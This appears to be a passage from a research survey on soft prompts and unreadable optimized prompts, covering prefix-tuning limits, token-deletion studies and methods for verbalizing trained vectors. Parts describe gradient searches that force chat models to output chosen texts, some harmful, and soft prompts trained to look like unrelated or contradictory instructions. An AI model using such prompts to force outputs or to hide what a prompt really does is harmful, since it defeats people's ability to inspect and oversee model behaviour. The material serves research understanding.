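If v is (0, 4) and α is 0.5, an old output of (2, 0) becomes (1, 2), and an old output of (4, 2) becomes (2, 3), so both move halfway towards v. The current token determines α, and therefore how far the output moves, but the output always moves towards v. With several prefix vectors, the output moves towards a weighted average of their values. The weights could vary from token to token, but Petrov and colleagues found that the division of attention among trained prefix vectors hardly changed with the input.

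In the first layer, the same formula applies to prompts made of words, so an instruction placed before a text also cannot change the relative attention among the text's tokens. The formula therefore does not distinguish soft prompts from ordinary ones, and it does not show whether v has anything to do with meaning.

Full fine-tuning can change the scores themselves, and Petrov and colleagues tested a case where this matters. They trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head to sort ten digits into ascending order, which it did correctly 91 per cent of the time. When they adapted it to sort in descending order, it was right 85 per cent of the time after full fine-tuning and 0 per cent of the time with a trained prefix. The head had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and the prefix could not reverse that order.

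Prefixes worked well when the model had already learned the task. Petrov and colleagues trained another small transformer on four tasks in equal shares: sorting up, sorting down, adding one to every digit and adding two. The input didn't indicate which task to do, so without a prefix the model in effect picked one at random. A prefix trained for one of the tasks raised accuracy on it to between 90 and 98 per cent. Such a prefix works as a condition that selects one of the tasks the model has learned.

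In a larger model trained on the same four tasks, a prefix could also combine two skills, reaching 93 per cent on sorting the digits and then adding one to each. But the best prefix reached only 1 per cent when the model had to replace each digit with the number of times it occurs.

Petrov and colleagues also used LoRA, which trains small additions to a model's weight matrices, to train a four-layer model on the counting task. LoRA reached 92 per cent, while a prefix with as many trainable numbers scored zero, so a shortage of trainable numbers does not explain the prefix's failure.

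### From one layer to any function

The formula covers only one layer. By the next layer, the prefix has already changed the vectors of the input tokens, so their relative attention can change too. Petrov and colleagues show that this effect is more limited than full fine-tuning, because the prefix adds terms to the attention score that depend on one token or the other, but no new way for the two tokens to interact.

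*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) disputes the view that prefixes cannot change attention patterns. In its experiments, prefixes significantly changed the attention patterns of large language models, and longer prefixes changed them more. This is compatible with the formula, since a longer prefix takes a larger share of attention and later layers receive altered vectors. The same analysis implies that a prefix has less influence on long inputs, because α gets smaller.

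Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly studied toy problems and that the limits they found may not carry over fully to large models. They wrote in their 2023 preprint that prompts and prefixes "cannot" learn new tasks that require new attention patterns. A later version, quoted by Genewein and colleagues, changes this to "may not be able to".

However, Petrov and colleagues constructed a transformer in which a single trained vector can make the model produce any sequence of tokens up to a given length. The vector encodes the whole sequence, and the model only reads it out. With a single token as the prompt, a model that always picks the most probable next token can produce at most one sequence per token in its vocabulary. They found a milder version of this effect in LLaMA-7B. Its 32,000 tokens, each used alone as the prompt, gave 24,426 different completions, whereas a partial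 search over vectors in the same position found 46,812.

That paper left open whether prefixes could make a transformer approximate any function. *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) showed that they can. The two papers are compatible because the result doesn't hold for every transformer. The first paper describes a model in which a layer multiplies everything by zero, so no prefix can restore the lost input.

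The formula also suggests how a prefix could have so much control. If the prefix is long enough, each kind of input token could put nearly all its attention on a different prefix vector. Then α would be close to 1, and that vector's value would replace nearly all of the old output. The prefix would act as a lookup table of answers, and pretraining would contribute little beyond the lookup. Such a prefix could perform a task the model never learned, but only because the prefix already contains the answers.

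### Six vectors against six coin flips

The coin predictors allow a cleaner comparison of soft and hard prompts because one can calculate the ideal forecasts. Genewein and colleagues tested a coin that lands heads 20 per cent of the time, and none of the 64 possible six-flip prompts reached the optimum. The networks had trained on coins of every bias, so the ideal forecast is 12.5 per cent heads after six tails and 25 per cent after five tails and a head, and no six-flip prompt gives 20 per cent. A short prompt also provides too little evidence to settle the coin's bias, so the predictor's forecast keeps changing as new flips come in.

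Six trained vectors reached the optimum on both a transformer and an LSTM. Genewein and colleagues trained them on sequences of 50 flips, and performance was only slightly worse on sequences of 200. Plots of the transformer's internal states show that the soft prompt puts it into states unlike those that real flips produce, which suggests that the vectors don't simply act like a longer run of flips, such as 20 heads in 100. The size of the vectors seems to matter. Each had 128 numbers, and trained prefixes with only two numbers per position fell short of the optimum.

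The extra freedom of soft prompts was not enough to make predictions optimal for an even mixture of a 20 per cent and an 80 per cent coin. Six vectors improved the predictions, but neither six nor 25 made them optimal. The Bayesian theory does not cover soft prompts, since no coin can produce them, but on this task they still fell short in the way the theory predicts for hard prompts.

Genewein and colleagues also tried soft prompts on an untrained transformer with random parameters. Six vectors brought its predictions of coin flips close to ideal, both for the mixture and for coins of every bias, though the predictions quickly got worse after 50 flips. Soft prompts had little effect on an untrained LSTM. One possible reason is that predicting these coins mostly requires tracking the share of heads, and an attention layer that averages its inputs already does something similar.

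An untrained network has learned no tasks for a prompt to select. Anything the untrained transformer's predictions reflected about the coins must therefore have come from the 256,000 sequences on which Genewein and colleagues trained the vectors.

### What the vectors learn from their examples

Zhong and colleagues' doubt about AutoPrompt is therefore more serious for soft prompts. Five tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry at most about 75 bits of information, while five vectors of 4,096 numbers, at 32 bits per number, can carry up to about 655,000.

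On the same fact-retrieval test with BERT, soft prompts of five vectors trained from random values scored 47.6 per cent. Soft prompts trained from the embeddings of the hand-written prompts scored 48.6 per cent, and AutoPrompt scored 42.2 per cent.

They then gave BERT random parameters, so that it contained no facts, and trained the prompts again. AutoPrompt answered no questions correctly, but soft prompts still answered 19.9 per cent correctly. Full fine-tuning of the same random network reached 19.8 per cent, so training a few vectors was about as effective at using the training facts as training the whole model. Nearly all the correct answers came from always giving the most common answer for each type of question, such as "French" for a person's native language, which is right 60 per cent of the time.

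Zhong and colleagues found the same strategy in the normal BERT. AutoPrompt's string for players' positions, which contains "skier" and "defensive", makes BERT answer "midfielder" more than 95 per cent of the time. Its accuracy is 41.7 per cent, the same as answering "midfielder" for every player, so the string does not seem to get BERT to recall what any particular player does. The soft prompt for the same relation scored only slightly higher, at 44.0 per cent.

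To separate guessing from recall, Zhong and colleagues divided the test facts into two groups. The first contains 10,546 facts that a model without BERT's pretrained knowledge could predict from the training facts. The second contains the other 23,493.

| Prompt | Predictable facts | Other facts |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| Soft prompt | 75.6% | 33.0% |

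Most of the soft prompts' advantage over the hand-written ones is on the predictable facts. But they also gained 8.7 points on the other facts, where the correct answers more likely came from BERT's own knowledge. Zhong and colleagues caution that some of these facts may also be predictable from the training examples in ways their controls did not detect.

The test with random parameters may also underestimate what prompts can learn from examples, because a random network is hard to steer. AutoPrompt scored zero on the random network, but for six relations it found strings that make the normal BERT nearly always produce the most common answer.

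*Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran a similar control with GPT-2, using trained prefixes to test for linguistic knowledge. When the model's parameters were random, the prefixes did barely better than always choosing the most common label. The prefixes outperformed separate classifiers trained on the model's internal states when GPT-2 was pretrained, but did worse than them when it was random. This suggests that prefixes rely more heavily on what the model learned in pretraining.

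### A prompt or a small piece of fine-tuning

Lester and colleagues contrast soft prompts with adapters, which are small trainable layers inserted between a model's frozen layers. An adapter changes the function the model computes, while a soft prompt changes only the function's input. By this standard, a soft prompt is a prompt and takes the place of p in P(d | p), just as a sentence does. Prefix tuning is a borderline case because it sets vectors inside the model that the model would otherwise compute. *Probing via Prompting* cites earlier work that treats prefixes as a kind of adapter.

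Soft prompts, like written prompts, depend on what the model learned in pretraining. T5 learned to fill gaps in text, and its pretraining output always began with a special marker. Full fine-tuning easily removes this pattern, but soft prompts for the original T5 worked well at only two of its five sizes, and on many tasks the mid-sized models never produced a valid answer. To make soft prompts reliable at every size, Lester and colleagues first had to train T5 further on continuing ordinary text.

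This dependence can also be an advantage. Lester and colleagues adapted the largest T5 to questions about Wikipedia articles, using either a soft prompt or full fine-tuning, and the two methods scored within 0.1 points of each other. On questions about textbooks, which were not in the training data, the soft prompt scored 66.8 and full fine-tuning 54.3. They suggest that a frozen model is less likely to memorize quirks of the training data. The evidence is weak, because the differences on five other sets of questions were under two points, and two of them favoured full fine-tuning.

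A soft prompt is trained as in fine-tuning, with the same labelled examples, loss and gradient descent. The experiments with random networks show that the vectors can store information from this training. With a large pretrained model, they probably store less of the skill itself, because the model already has most of it. They may still store which answers are allowed and how common each one is, which a user would normally have to put into words.

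Soft prompts are therefore strong evidence for the argument's first premise, at least in large models, but poor evidence for the second. They contain no statement about the task, but training them puts information about it into them. This also makes them a doubtful guide to ordinary prompts. People don't fit a sentence like "Describe the star formation process." to labelled examples before using it, so its effect has to come from what the model learned about such sentences in its own training.

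## Which parts of an unreadable prompt do the work

A hard prompt consists of separate tokens, so researchers can delete or swap them one at a time and see how the output changes. This directly tests the argument's second premise, that the text of such prompts has nothing to do with the task. If the premise is true, the tokens that affect the output should have no recognizable connection to it.

Rakotonirina and colleagues took passages from Wikipedia and had Pythia-6.9B, a base model, continue each one, always choosing the most probable next token. They dropped continuations that overlapped with the rest of the article, since the model might have memorized those. For each remaining continuation, they used a version of greedy coordinate gradient to search for a ten-token prompt that would make Pythia produce exactly the same words. The main set has 208 prompts. One contains "autoimmune" and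 "antibodies" among punctuation and word fragments, and ends in "they". Pythia continues it with "attack the body's own tissues."

These prompts have a narrower job than the unreadable twins, since each only has to produce one sentence ending, 8.4 tokens long on average.

### Deleting tokens

The first test deleted each token in turn, kept the deletion if the continuation stayed exactly the same, and stopped when no further deletion worked. It shortened 73.2 per cent of the prompts, by an average of 2.6 tokens, so about a fifth of all the tokens could be removed without changing the continuation. These tokens are probably there because the search has to return ten tokens. Digits, punctuation, bits of code and other non-linguistic tokens made up 46.6 per cent of the deleted tokens but 24.1 per cent of those that remained. The deleted words were typically function words such as "was" and "the",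 while nouns, verbs and adjectives tended to remain.

Some of the apparent noise in these strings is therefore real noise. Rakotonirina and colleagues repeated the test on five other models and describe the results as similar, but the amount of noise varied a lot. Deletion shortened 60 per cent of the prompts for Pythia-1.4B and for two base models from another open family, OLMo, and 86 per cent for Pythia-12B. For OLMo-7B-Instruct, the only instruction-tuned model tested, it shortened 27 per cent, and the average prompt lost 0.4 tokens. That result comes from only 104 prompts, but it is a reason not to assume that prompts for chat models contain as much noise.

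### The last token

The last token could almost never be deleted without changing the continuation, and its connection with the continuation is usually easy to see, as in "they attack". To check this, Rakotonirina and colleagues counted how often pairs of neighbouring tokens occur in the Pile, the collection of texts on which Pythia was trained. Most pairs inside the unreadable prompts never occur there, but the pair formed by the prompt's last token and the continuation's first is about as common as a pair in ordinary text.

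The search probably ends up with such tokens because the prompt has to produce the right first word of the continuation, and the simplest way to do that is to end on a word that people often write before it. In one case, the original prompt was a Wikipedia passage that broke off at "Robert Humanick of Slant Magazine wrote," followed by an opening quotation mark, and Pythia's continuation called the film a mess worth seeing. The unreadable prompt for this continuation contains "critics" and also ends in an opening quotation mark.

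### Keywords and fillers

The second test replaced each token in the shortened prompts with each of the 10,000 most frequent tokens in the Pile and recorded whether the continuation changed. For 76.4 per cent of the tokens, at least one substitute left the continuation unchanged. The mean number of such substitutes per token was 303 but the median was 15, so a minority of tokens had a great many and most had few.

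Rakotonirina and colleagues use "keywords" to mean tokens that few others can replace. They compared each keyword's substitutes using FastText, a set of word vectors in which related words lie close together, and found that the substitutes were on average close in meaning. For example, "Irish" can replace "Ireland", and "Iran" can replace "Tehran". Other pairs are less closely related, such as "then" for "before" or "leaving" for "forming".

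Fillers are tokens that many unrelated tokens can replace, although deleting them changes the output. The most common substitutes are digits, word fragments and pieces of names. Rakotonirina and colleagues conjecture that digits appear where the continuation depends on there being some quantity or date but not on which one, and that a surname like "Moore" or "Smith" may stand for any typical North American name. If so, even some fillers carry a little information.

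The word "filler" can also mislead because filler tokens are far from inert, at least by the strict standard that the continuation must stay the same word for word. In their printed examples, the dividing line between fillers and other tokens is 50 working substitutes, so a filler with 60 still fails with 9,940 of the 10,000 candidates. On average over all tokens, about 3 per cent of candidates work. This explains why Melamed and colleagues, who replaced each token with a single fixed substitute, found that nearly every token seemed to matter.

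### One prompt, token by token

Pythia continues one of the shortened prompts, "stylish 1876 painting escaped creditors Anne decides", with "to sell it to pay off her debts." Rakotonirina and colleagues print two replacements for this prompt, which provide some evidence about most of its words.

The last word, "decides", is normally followed by "to" and a verb in English. "Creditors" is the obvious source of the debts. When a pair of brackets replaces it, the continuation becomes "to take a break from her work and go for a walk", which mentions neither the debts nor the sale. "Anne" presumably accounts for "her". But when "Im" replaces "Anne", the continuation becomes "to sell it to a wealthy collector." The debts disappear here too, even though "creditors" is still in the prompt, so a keyword's effect depends on the words around it.

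"It" probably refers to "Painting", and a painting can be sold. "1876" is a number, and numbers often work as filler. "Stylish" and "escaped" have no clear function, but the deletion test would have removed them if the model had produced the same continuation without them.

This prompt is easier to read than many. Someone who saw only these seven words might well guess a story about a woman, a painting and money troubles, but would have to infer that Anne owns the painting or owes anything.

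### Spotting the important tokens

The four authors also labelled tokens by hand as important or unimportant for the continuation. The important tokens had a median of 2 substitutes and the unimportant ones a median of 35, so their judgments broadly agree with the replacement test. All four labelled a sample of about 50 tokens, and at least three of them agreed on 89.8 per cent of it. If they had chosen labels by tossing coins, at least three would have agreed on 62.5 per cent of tokens on average.

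The people who labeled the prompts could see the continuation while they worked, and anyone who knows that a sentence ends in "debts" will mark "creditors" as important. The labels therefore show that the connections are visible in hindsight, which is more than one would expect if the prompts were meaningless. To find out whether a person could read the prompt, one would have to show people the prompt alone and ask them what comes next, preferably people who had not designed the study.

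### Order and combination

Rakotonirina and colleagues also shuffled the tokens, which left little overlap between the old and new continuations. On a version of BLEU that gives identical texts a score of 1, the overlap was 0.03 when they shuffled every token and 0.06 when they shuffled all but the last. They had expected shuffling to do little harm as long as the last token stayed in place.

One likely reason, as with the twins, is that shuffling separates word pieces and breaks up short phrases. When two neighbouring tokens in a prompt also occur side by side in the Pile, in either order, the prompt has them in the more common order 60.5 per cent of the time, so there is some local order, but only a little more than chance would give.

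Parts of a prompt also seem to contribute separately to the output. One prompt contains "Phoenix" and leads Pythia to write "making it the largest city in Arizona." Replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changes the last word to "Canada". In another prompt, changing "feather" to "bands" turns "as if they were a single bird" into "as if they were a single band".

These examples are more striking than the average. Rakotonirina and colleagues found that, for small changes of this kind, the replacement token was closer in meaning to the new word in the continuation than to the old one in 59 per cent of cases, against 48 per cent for the original token. The 11-point gap supports only a tendency. They conclude that the prompts work at least partly by combining the meanings of their parts, which some would count as a mark of language.

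### The same cuts in ordinary text

The original Wikipedia passages gave similar results. More than 99.5 per cent of them could be shortened without changing the continuation, and deletion removed an average of 23.8 tokens out of 39, or 61 per cent. In 95 per cent of the passages, some of the deleted tokens were among the last ten, so the unneeded tokens were not only in the early context. The remaining text was often a list of words or resembled a telegram. The last token was again the hardest to remove, even more so than in the unreadable prompts, and the replacement test again found keywords and fillers. Shuffling was just as destructive, with scores of 0.02 when all tokens were shuffled and 0.03 when the last one stayed fixed.

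Rakotonirina and colleagues suggest that language models may rely on a simplified model of language in which not every token has a grammatical function. Their result weakens the contrast between unreadable prompts and ordinary English, because much of the oddness of unreadable prompts also appears in good English after some words are cut. It doesn't show that a model treats uncut English as a list of keywords. A person can also complete "parents are going through a" without the rest of the passage, but would still understand the rest if it were there. Whether the two kinds of prompt produce similar activity inside the model is a separate question.

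### Which sentences a string can elicit

All but one of these models were base models that continue text. Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, used chat models and longer prompts. They started from exclamation marks and ran greedy coordinate gradient for 1,000 steps to find 20 tokens that would make Vicuna or the chat version of Llama 2 answer with a chosen text. Their harmless targets were 200 opening sentences from Wikipedia articles, 200 news headlines and 200 opening sentences from office emails. The table shows how often the answer contained the exact target.

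| Target | Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 66% | 71% | 40% | 30% |
| Headlines | 40% | 44% | 29% | 13% |
| Emails | 35% | 35% | 20% | 13% |

Wikipedia sentences were also the most predictable of the three kinds of text for the models. Cherepanova and Zou found no clear link between predictability and success for individual targets, but when they used random strings of tokens as targets, the search succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time. Success also fell with the target's length, from 91 per cent for targets of up to ten tokens to below 20 per cent for those of more than 22 tokens on Vicuna-7B, and from 71 to below 10 per cent on Llama 2 7B. These figures include a fourth set of targets, which were harmful. Lengthening the prompt from 20 to 30 tokens increased success on Wikipedia sentences from 40 to 67 per cent with Llama 2 7B.

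Unreadable prompts work best when they lead to a short text of a kind the model is already likely to produce, and they need more tokens to do more, so they don't give arbitrary control over the output. Both limits fit the idea that a prompt has to supply some information about its target.

To see whether prompts contain information about their targets, Cherepanova and Zou counted the tokens they shared. On average, only about 2 of the 20 tokens in a prompt also appeared in the target, and prompts with more shared tokens were not significantly more successful. But this count misses a good deal of the information. For the headline "Regina police searching for 39-year-old woman missing for a week", the prompt that elicited it from Llama 2 7B contains most of the headline, in the fragments "thirty nin woman", "week", "Regina" and "Police searching", along with "titre", French for "title". An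 exact match would miss the age because the prompt gives it in words instead of digits.

Other tokens indicate where a text comes from. Prompts for Wikipedia sentences often contain "wiki", "ipedia" or "Wikipedia", although these never appear in the targets, and prompts for headlines sometimes contain "news" or "title". Much like the caller's accent at the bank, a token like "wiki" is evidence about the source of the text, not about the footballer or the worm that the target sentence describes. Under the Bayesian theory, a good prompt should provide evidence about the source.

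The chat models sometimes treated a string as a garbled message. In one failed search, the prompt was meant to produce an email sentence about the abstract for a presentation on 23 October, but Llama 2 called it "a cryptic message" and offered an interpretation.

### How easily the prompts break

Removing or replacing a single token made more than 70 per cent of the successful prompts fail, and changing two or more made over 90 per cent fail. Removing all the punctuation made 97 per cent of the prompts for the Llama 2 models fail. Cherepanova and Zou therefore call the prompts very fragile. This at first seems to contradict the finding that most of Pythia's prompts still work with a token removed.

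The two results are compatible. Rakotonirina and colleagues looked for a token they could remove without changing the output, while Cherepanova and Zou picked tokens at random. If about a fifth of the tokens are removable, as in Pythia's prompts, deleting one at random will break the prompt about four times out of five. Both studies also count a prompt as broken if the output changes even slightly.

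Small changes are less likely to count as failures when a task has fixed labels. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Discrete Prompts*, Ishibashi, Bollegala and colleagues (2023) used AutoPrompt to find ten-token prompts for RoBERTa-large to decide whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. On CommitmentBank, a collection of short texts, the prompts averaged 68.3 per cent accuracy. Shuffling their tokens reduced accuracy to 54.2 per cent. Deleting one token reduced it to between 59.4 and 65.6 per cent, depending on the token's position, and deleting seven at random reduced it to 54.8 per cent.

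The paper's abstract describes such prompts as highly sensitive to deletion, while its conclusion describes them as relatively robust to it. Both descriptions fit the results. Deletion does reduce performance, but gradually, unlike the sudden failures in the studies that required exact words. No single position stood out the way the last token does in Pythia's prompts. That makes sense because RoBERTa fills in a blank using the text on both sides, and here the prompt came after the blank.

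Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that AutoPrompt's strings depend more on word order than hand-written prompts do, since shuffling the hand-written prompt lowered accuracy only from 95.1 to 92.7 per cent. But the hand-written prompt was just a question mark, a vertical bar and a comma placed around the two texts and the blank, so there was no sentence to scramble. They had also fine-tuned the whole model with this prompt, whereas they kept the model frozen for AutoPrompt, so most of its ability at the task presumably came from the updated parameters. We can therefore learn little from the comparison about how unreadable prompts differ from written instructions.

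Testing the strings on a second dataset for the same task gives a better clue to what they contain, because an instruction to judge whether one text implies another would apply to both datasets. Prompts found on CommitmentBank scored 36.1 per cent on the second dataset, MNLI, where guessing among three labels would score about 33. But prompts found on MNLI itself scored only 37.7 per cent there, and the fine-tuned models also transferred badly, so the low score may be due to the datasets.

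### Association or statement

The second premise is too strong for many of these prompts. They often contain the topic of the output, sometimes most of its words, and a last token that leads into it. They carry this content without grammar, as a badly damaged telegram can. The evidence for this is strongest for prompts optimized to produce a particular sentence, and weaker for classification prompts such as AutoPrompt's.

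A defender of the premise can reply that a keyword can work without conveying a message. "Creditors" makes "debts" more probable in almost any English text, regardless of who owes money to whom. The substitutes for keywords pass only a crude version of the paraphrase test, as we would expect if keywords work by association. "Irish" and "Ireland", for example, share a topic, but one can't normally replace the other in a sentence.

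The shuffling tests can't settle this, because they break up words and phrases as well as changing what a prompt might state. A sharper test would keep the words intact but reverse a relation between them, for example by making the creditors escape from Anne, and check whether the continuation changes to match. A person reading the original prompt would fill in what it leaves out by guessing that Anne is in debt and owns the painting. Pythia's output is consistent with that guess, but equally consistent with "creditors" and "painting" each making certain words more likely.

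## Whether a soft prompt can be put into words

Rakotonirina and colleagues could test "creditors" because it is a word, but a soft prompt consists of trained vectors, with no words to delete or swap. To test whether its content matters, a researcher first has to find out what that content might be. The obvious method is to replace each vector with the token whose embedding is nearest to it and read the result.

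Lester and colleagues tried to interpret their soft prompts for T5 by listing the five tokens nearest to each vector. These tokens were usually related in meaning. One vector's neighbours, for example, were "entirely", "completely", "totally", "altogether" and "100%". Random vectors showed no such clusters. The names of the possible answers also often appeared among the neighbours, even when training had not started from them. This fits the suspicion that soft prompts store which answers are allowed.

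The neighbours made little sense when read in order, but some hinted at a topic. The words "science", "technology" and "engineering" came up often in prompts for BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, about a fifth of which concern nature and science. The neighbours therefore resemble the keywords in unreadable strings, which suggest a topic without stating a task.

### A prompt disguised as another text

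These hints can be completely misleading. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, trained soft prompts to solve a task while staying close to a text that had nothing to do with it. Training minimized

combined loss = task loss + γ × distance

where the distance is the squared distance between each trained vector and the embedding of the matching token in the chosen text, averaged over positions. The weight γ was usually 0.01, and training started from the text's own embeddings.

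They chose 62 texts: 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random samples from the Pile, including a line of program code. For each of five classification tasks, they then trained a GPT-2-large prompt near each text. The table compares these prompts with soft prompts of the same length trained without the distance term. The last column shows how well the nearest tokens matched the chosen text, where 100 is a perfect match.

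| Task | Accuracy, trained freely | Accuracy, near an irrelevant text | Match with the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews, 2 labels) | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1 |
| SST-5 (film reviews, 5 labels) | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2 |
| AG News (news topics) | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4 |
| Subj (subjective or objective) | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9 |
| TREC (type of answer wanted) | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1 |

One soft prompt sorted news stories with 89.2 per cent accuracy, although its nearest tokens formed an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. The text can even contradict the task, as when a prompt that classifies sentiment reads as an instruction to reverse it. Combining high accuracy with an unrelated text was harder for prompts of four tokens and easier in larger models. On SST-2, the relative loss of accuracy fell from 1.2 per cent in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2 per cent in the largest.

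Khashabi and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that infinitely many soft prompts share one reading, because each token is the nearest token to a whole region of vectors. The second is that the vectors enter below the first layer, so a deep model can turn small differences between them into large differences in output. The earlier example with tokens at 1, 0 and −1 illustrates the first reason, since the token at 0 is nearest to both 0.4 and −0.4, but the loss is zero at 0.4 and 0.64 at −0.4.

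Sometimes a prompt differed from its chosen text by a word related to the task. One text ends in "passive sheep", but a prompt trained near it for SST-5 ended in "terrible sheep". "Terrible" is one of the five answers in that task, and this prompt scored 53.6 per cent, against 51.2 for one that matched the text exactly. In a prompt trained near the program code, "terrible" replaced a comma.

Khashabi and colleagues also trained prompts to stay near true descriptions of the five tasks. These prompts lost about 1.5 per cent of their accuracy on average, the same as prompts near irrelevant texts, and the paper concludes that continuous prompts "don't relate to the task being solved". That conclusion is too strong, because GPT-2 is a base model and a true description might not have helped it much even as ordinary text. The experiment refutes the assumption that the nearest text describes what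 a vector does. It doesn't show that the vectors carry no information about the task, or that the texts nearest to ordinary soft prompts, which nobody has pushed towards a false text, are as misleading as these. The paper leaves open whether there is a better way to read soft prompts.

### Training a prompt to be readable

One response is to train prompts to be readable. In *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) ask that a prompt be faithful, meaning that its nearest text does what the vectors do, and scrutable, meaning that people can understand that text. A hard prompt, which is made of tokens, is automatically faithful, so they added a penalty for high perplexity to RLPrompt, Deng and colleagues' search over tokens. The trade-off they found between readability and performance is therefore a result about hard prompts, despite the paper's title.

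On the film-review task SST-2, using the small model DistilGPT-2, the search without a perplexity penalty found "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly", which reached 81 per cent accuracy. With a small penalty, it found "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely", which reached 71 per cent. When the search considered only perplexity, accuracy fell to 50 per cent, the level of guessing. The prompts with lower perplexity were still not about film reviews, and one repeated "Manager" seven times. Low perplexity is a poor measure of whether a prompt makes sense, since a repeated word is easy to predict.

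Patel and colleagues call the trade-off between readability and accuracy fundamental, but Shi and colleagues found readable prompts for the same task on GPT-2-large without losing accuracy. The loss that Patel and colleagues found may be due more to the search method and the size of the model than to a general limit of readable prompts.

### Having the model describe its own prompt

A different response is to leave the vectors alone and use the model to interpret them. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, do this with a method called InSPEcT:

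1. Run the model on the soft prompt and save the vectors it computes at those positions in some layer.
2. Write a second prompt that lists descriptions of several other classification tasks with their labels, followed by a row of placeholders, one for each vector in the soft prompt.
3. Run the model on this second prompt, but overwrite the placeholders' vectors in some layer with the saved ones.
4. Let the model continue the text.

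If the model treats the saved vectors as something like a task description, it should continue the list by describing that task. For a prompt trained on SST-2, the Llama 2 chat model generated "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". For one trained on news topics, it generated "Sports? Technology? Business? World?"

Ramati and colleagues scored the descriptions by the share of the task's labels they contained and by their overlap with reference descriptions. They trained 12 soft prompts per task and saved copies during training, so they could compare poor prompts with good ones. Prompts that did better at their task had better descriptions, for every task and prompt length they report. We would expect this if the descriptions reflect information that training puts into the vectors.

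Some of each description does not come from the soft prompt, however. The second prompt supplies the form, and the model fills in what such tasks usually look like. Several descriptions for SST-2 offer "neutral" as a third answer, although the task has only two, and one for news topics adds politics. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) also report, in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, that the method produces nonsense with most choices of the two layers. On their own collection of classification tasks, InSPEcT named none of the correct labels, even with a pair of layers picked on training tasks from the same collection.

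They instead generated 5,500 small classification tasks, trained a soft prompt of 20 vectors for each, and fine-tuned a copy of Llama 3.1 to translate the vectors into the task's labels. On new tasks, this translator produced 80 per cent of the labels. For a task about drums, pianos, violins, flutes and guitars, it listed all five and added harp, cello and banjo. A second translator, trained on more varied tasks, wrote full instructions. When used as prompts, the instructions achieved on average 32 per cent of the soft prompts' performance. The vectors therefore contain information about the task that a trained model can put into words, but the resulting text works much less well as a prompt.

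### Predicting an effect and explaining it

A description of a soft prompt can predict what the prompt does without the prompt working by conveying that description. Suppose, similarly, that someone drinks strong coffee believing it is decaffeinated. They correctly describe themselves as "alert", and telling them "Stay alert!" would have had some of the same effect, but the caffeine did not wake them up by conveying that description.

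InSPEcT provides evidence that descriptions of soft prompts can predict a model's behaviour. In one test, Ramati and colleagues trained soft prompts on SNLI, a dataset in which certain words happen to occur with certain labels. When a prompt's description contained such a word, the model was more likely to overuse the matching label on examples with that word. But they acknowledge that they didn't test for causation, which would mean changing a description, turning it back into vectors and checking whether the model's behaviour changes to match.

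### New words and their synonyms

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) make the most thorough attempt to check such descriptions. They add a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B, a small instruction-tuned model from Google, and train only its embedding. The word is in effect a one-vector soft prompt placed inside a sentence, as in "Give me a ___ answer." The training examples pair such requests with answers of one kind, for instance flattering ones. After training, they ask Gemma what the word means, although the training examples never define it.

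They check the reply by putting it in place of the new word and measuring whether it has the same effect, a method they call plug-in evaluation. The table gives the results for seven words, on a scale where 0 is Gemma's usual behaviour and 100 is that of the training examples.

| Kind of answer | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36 | 39 | 24 |
| Short | 105 | 110 | 58 |
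| One sentence | 98 | 98 | 86 |
| Uses "like" often | 103 | 32 | 5 |
| Flattering | 103 | 100 | 33 |
| Refusal | 95 | 76 | 44 |
| Wrong | 103 | 127 | 24 |

The descriptions score 83 on average, almost as high as the words themselves, which score 92. But Gemma only answered 12 questions about each word, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model, condensed the answers into one instruction. Every question also asked for an answer of the trained kind, so Gemma's replies could show the behaviour as well as describe it. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this happened with "like", which Gemma kept using in its replies. A good summary of the behaviour would pass the test whether or not Gemma could say what the word meant.

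A high score doesn't guarantee a correct description either. The training examples for "wrong" were factually incorrect answers, but the description specifies single random words, random strings of characters or truncated answers. It still scored higher than the examples.

Gemma itself produces the one-word synonyms, and they work much less well. Many seem to reflect the word that training started from rather than the effect it produced. The word for frequent use of "like" began as a copy of the embedding for "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", none of which had much effect. The word for short answers began as "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact" and "precise". As with the disguised prompts, a vector can acquire a new effect while still resembling the word it started from.

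The oddest synonym, "lack", came from an informal trial. Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for ten synonyms of a new word that had been trained to produce one-sentence answers. Gemma's list included "lack", along with a claim that the new word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without". When they then asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not been trained on the new word, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. They call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that affects models much as the original does but seems to people to be unrelated to it.

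The transfer to Gemini shows that "lack" does not depend on a quirk of Gemma's new vector. It is less certain that the synonym is machine-only, because the researchers relied on their own judgement that people would find it unrelated. A waiter asked for "a lack coffee" might well guess that something should be left out. Not every odd request shortens replies, since "a record answer" left the length unchanged, but "a text answer" shortened Gemma's replies about as much as "lack" did. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) reports that a model asked about a neologism occasionally makes up new words instead of finding an existing one.

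### A preference recovered from numbers

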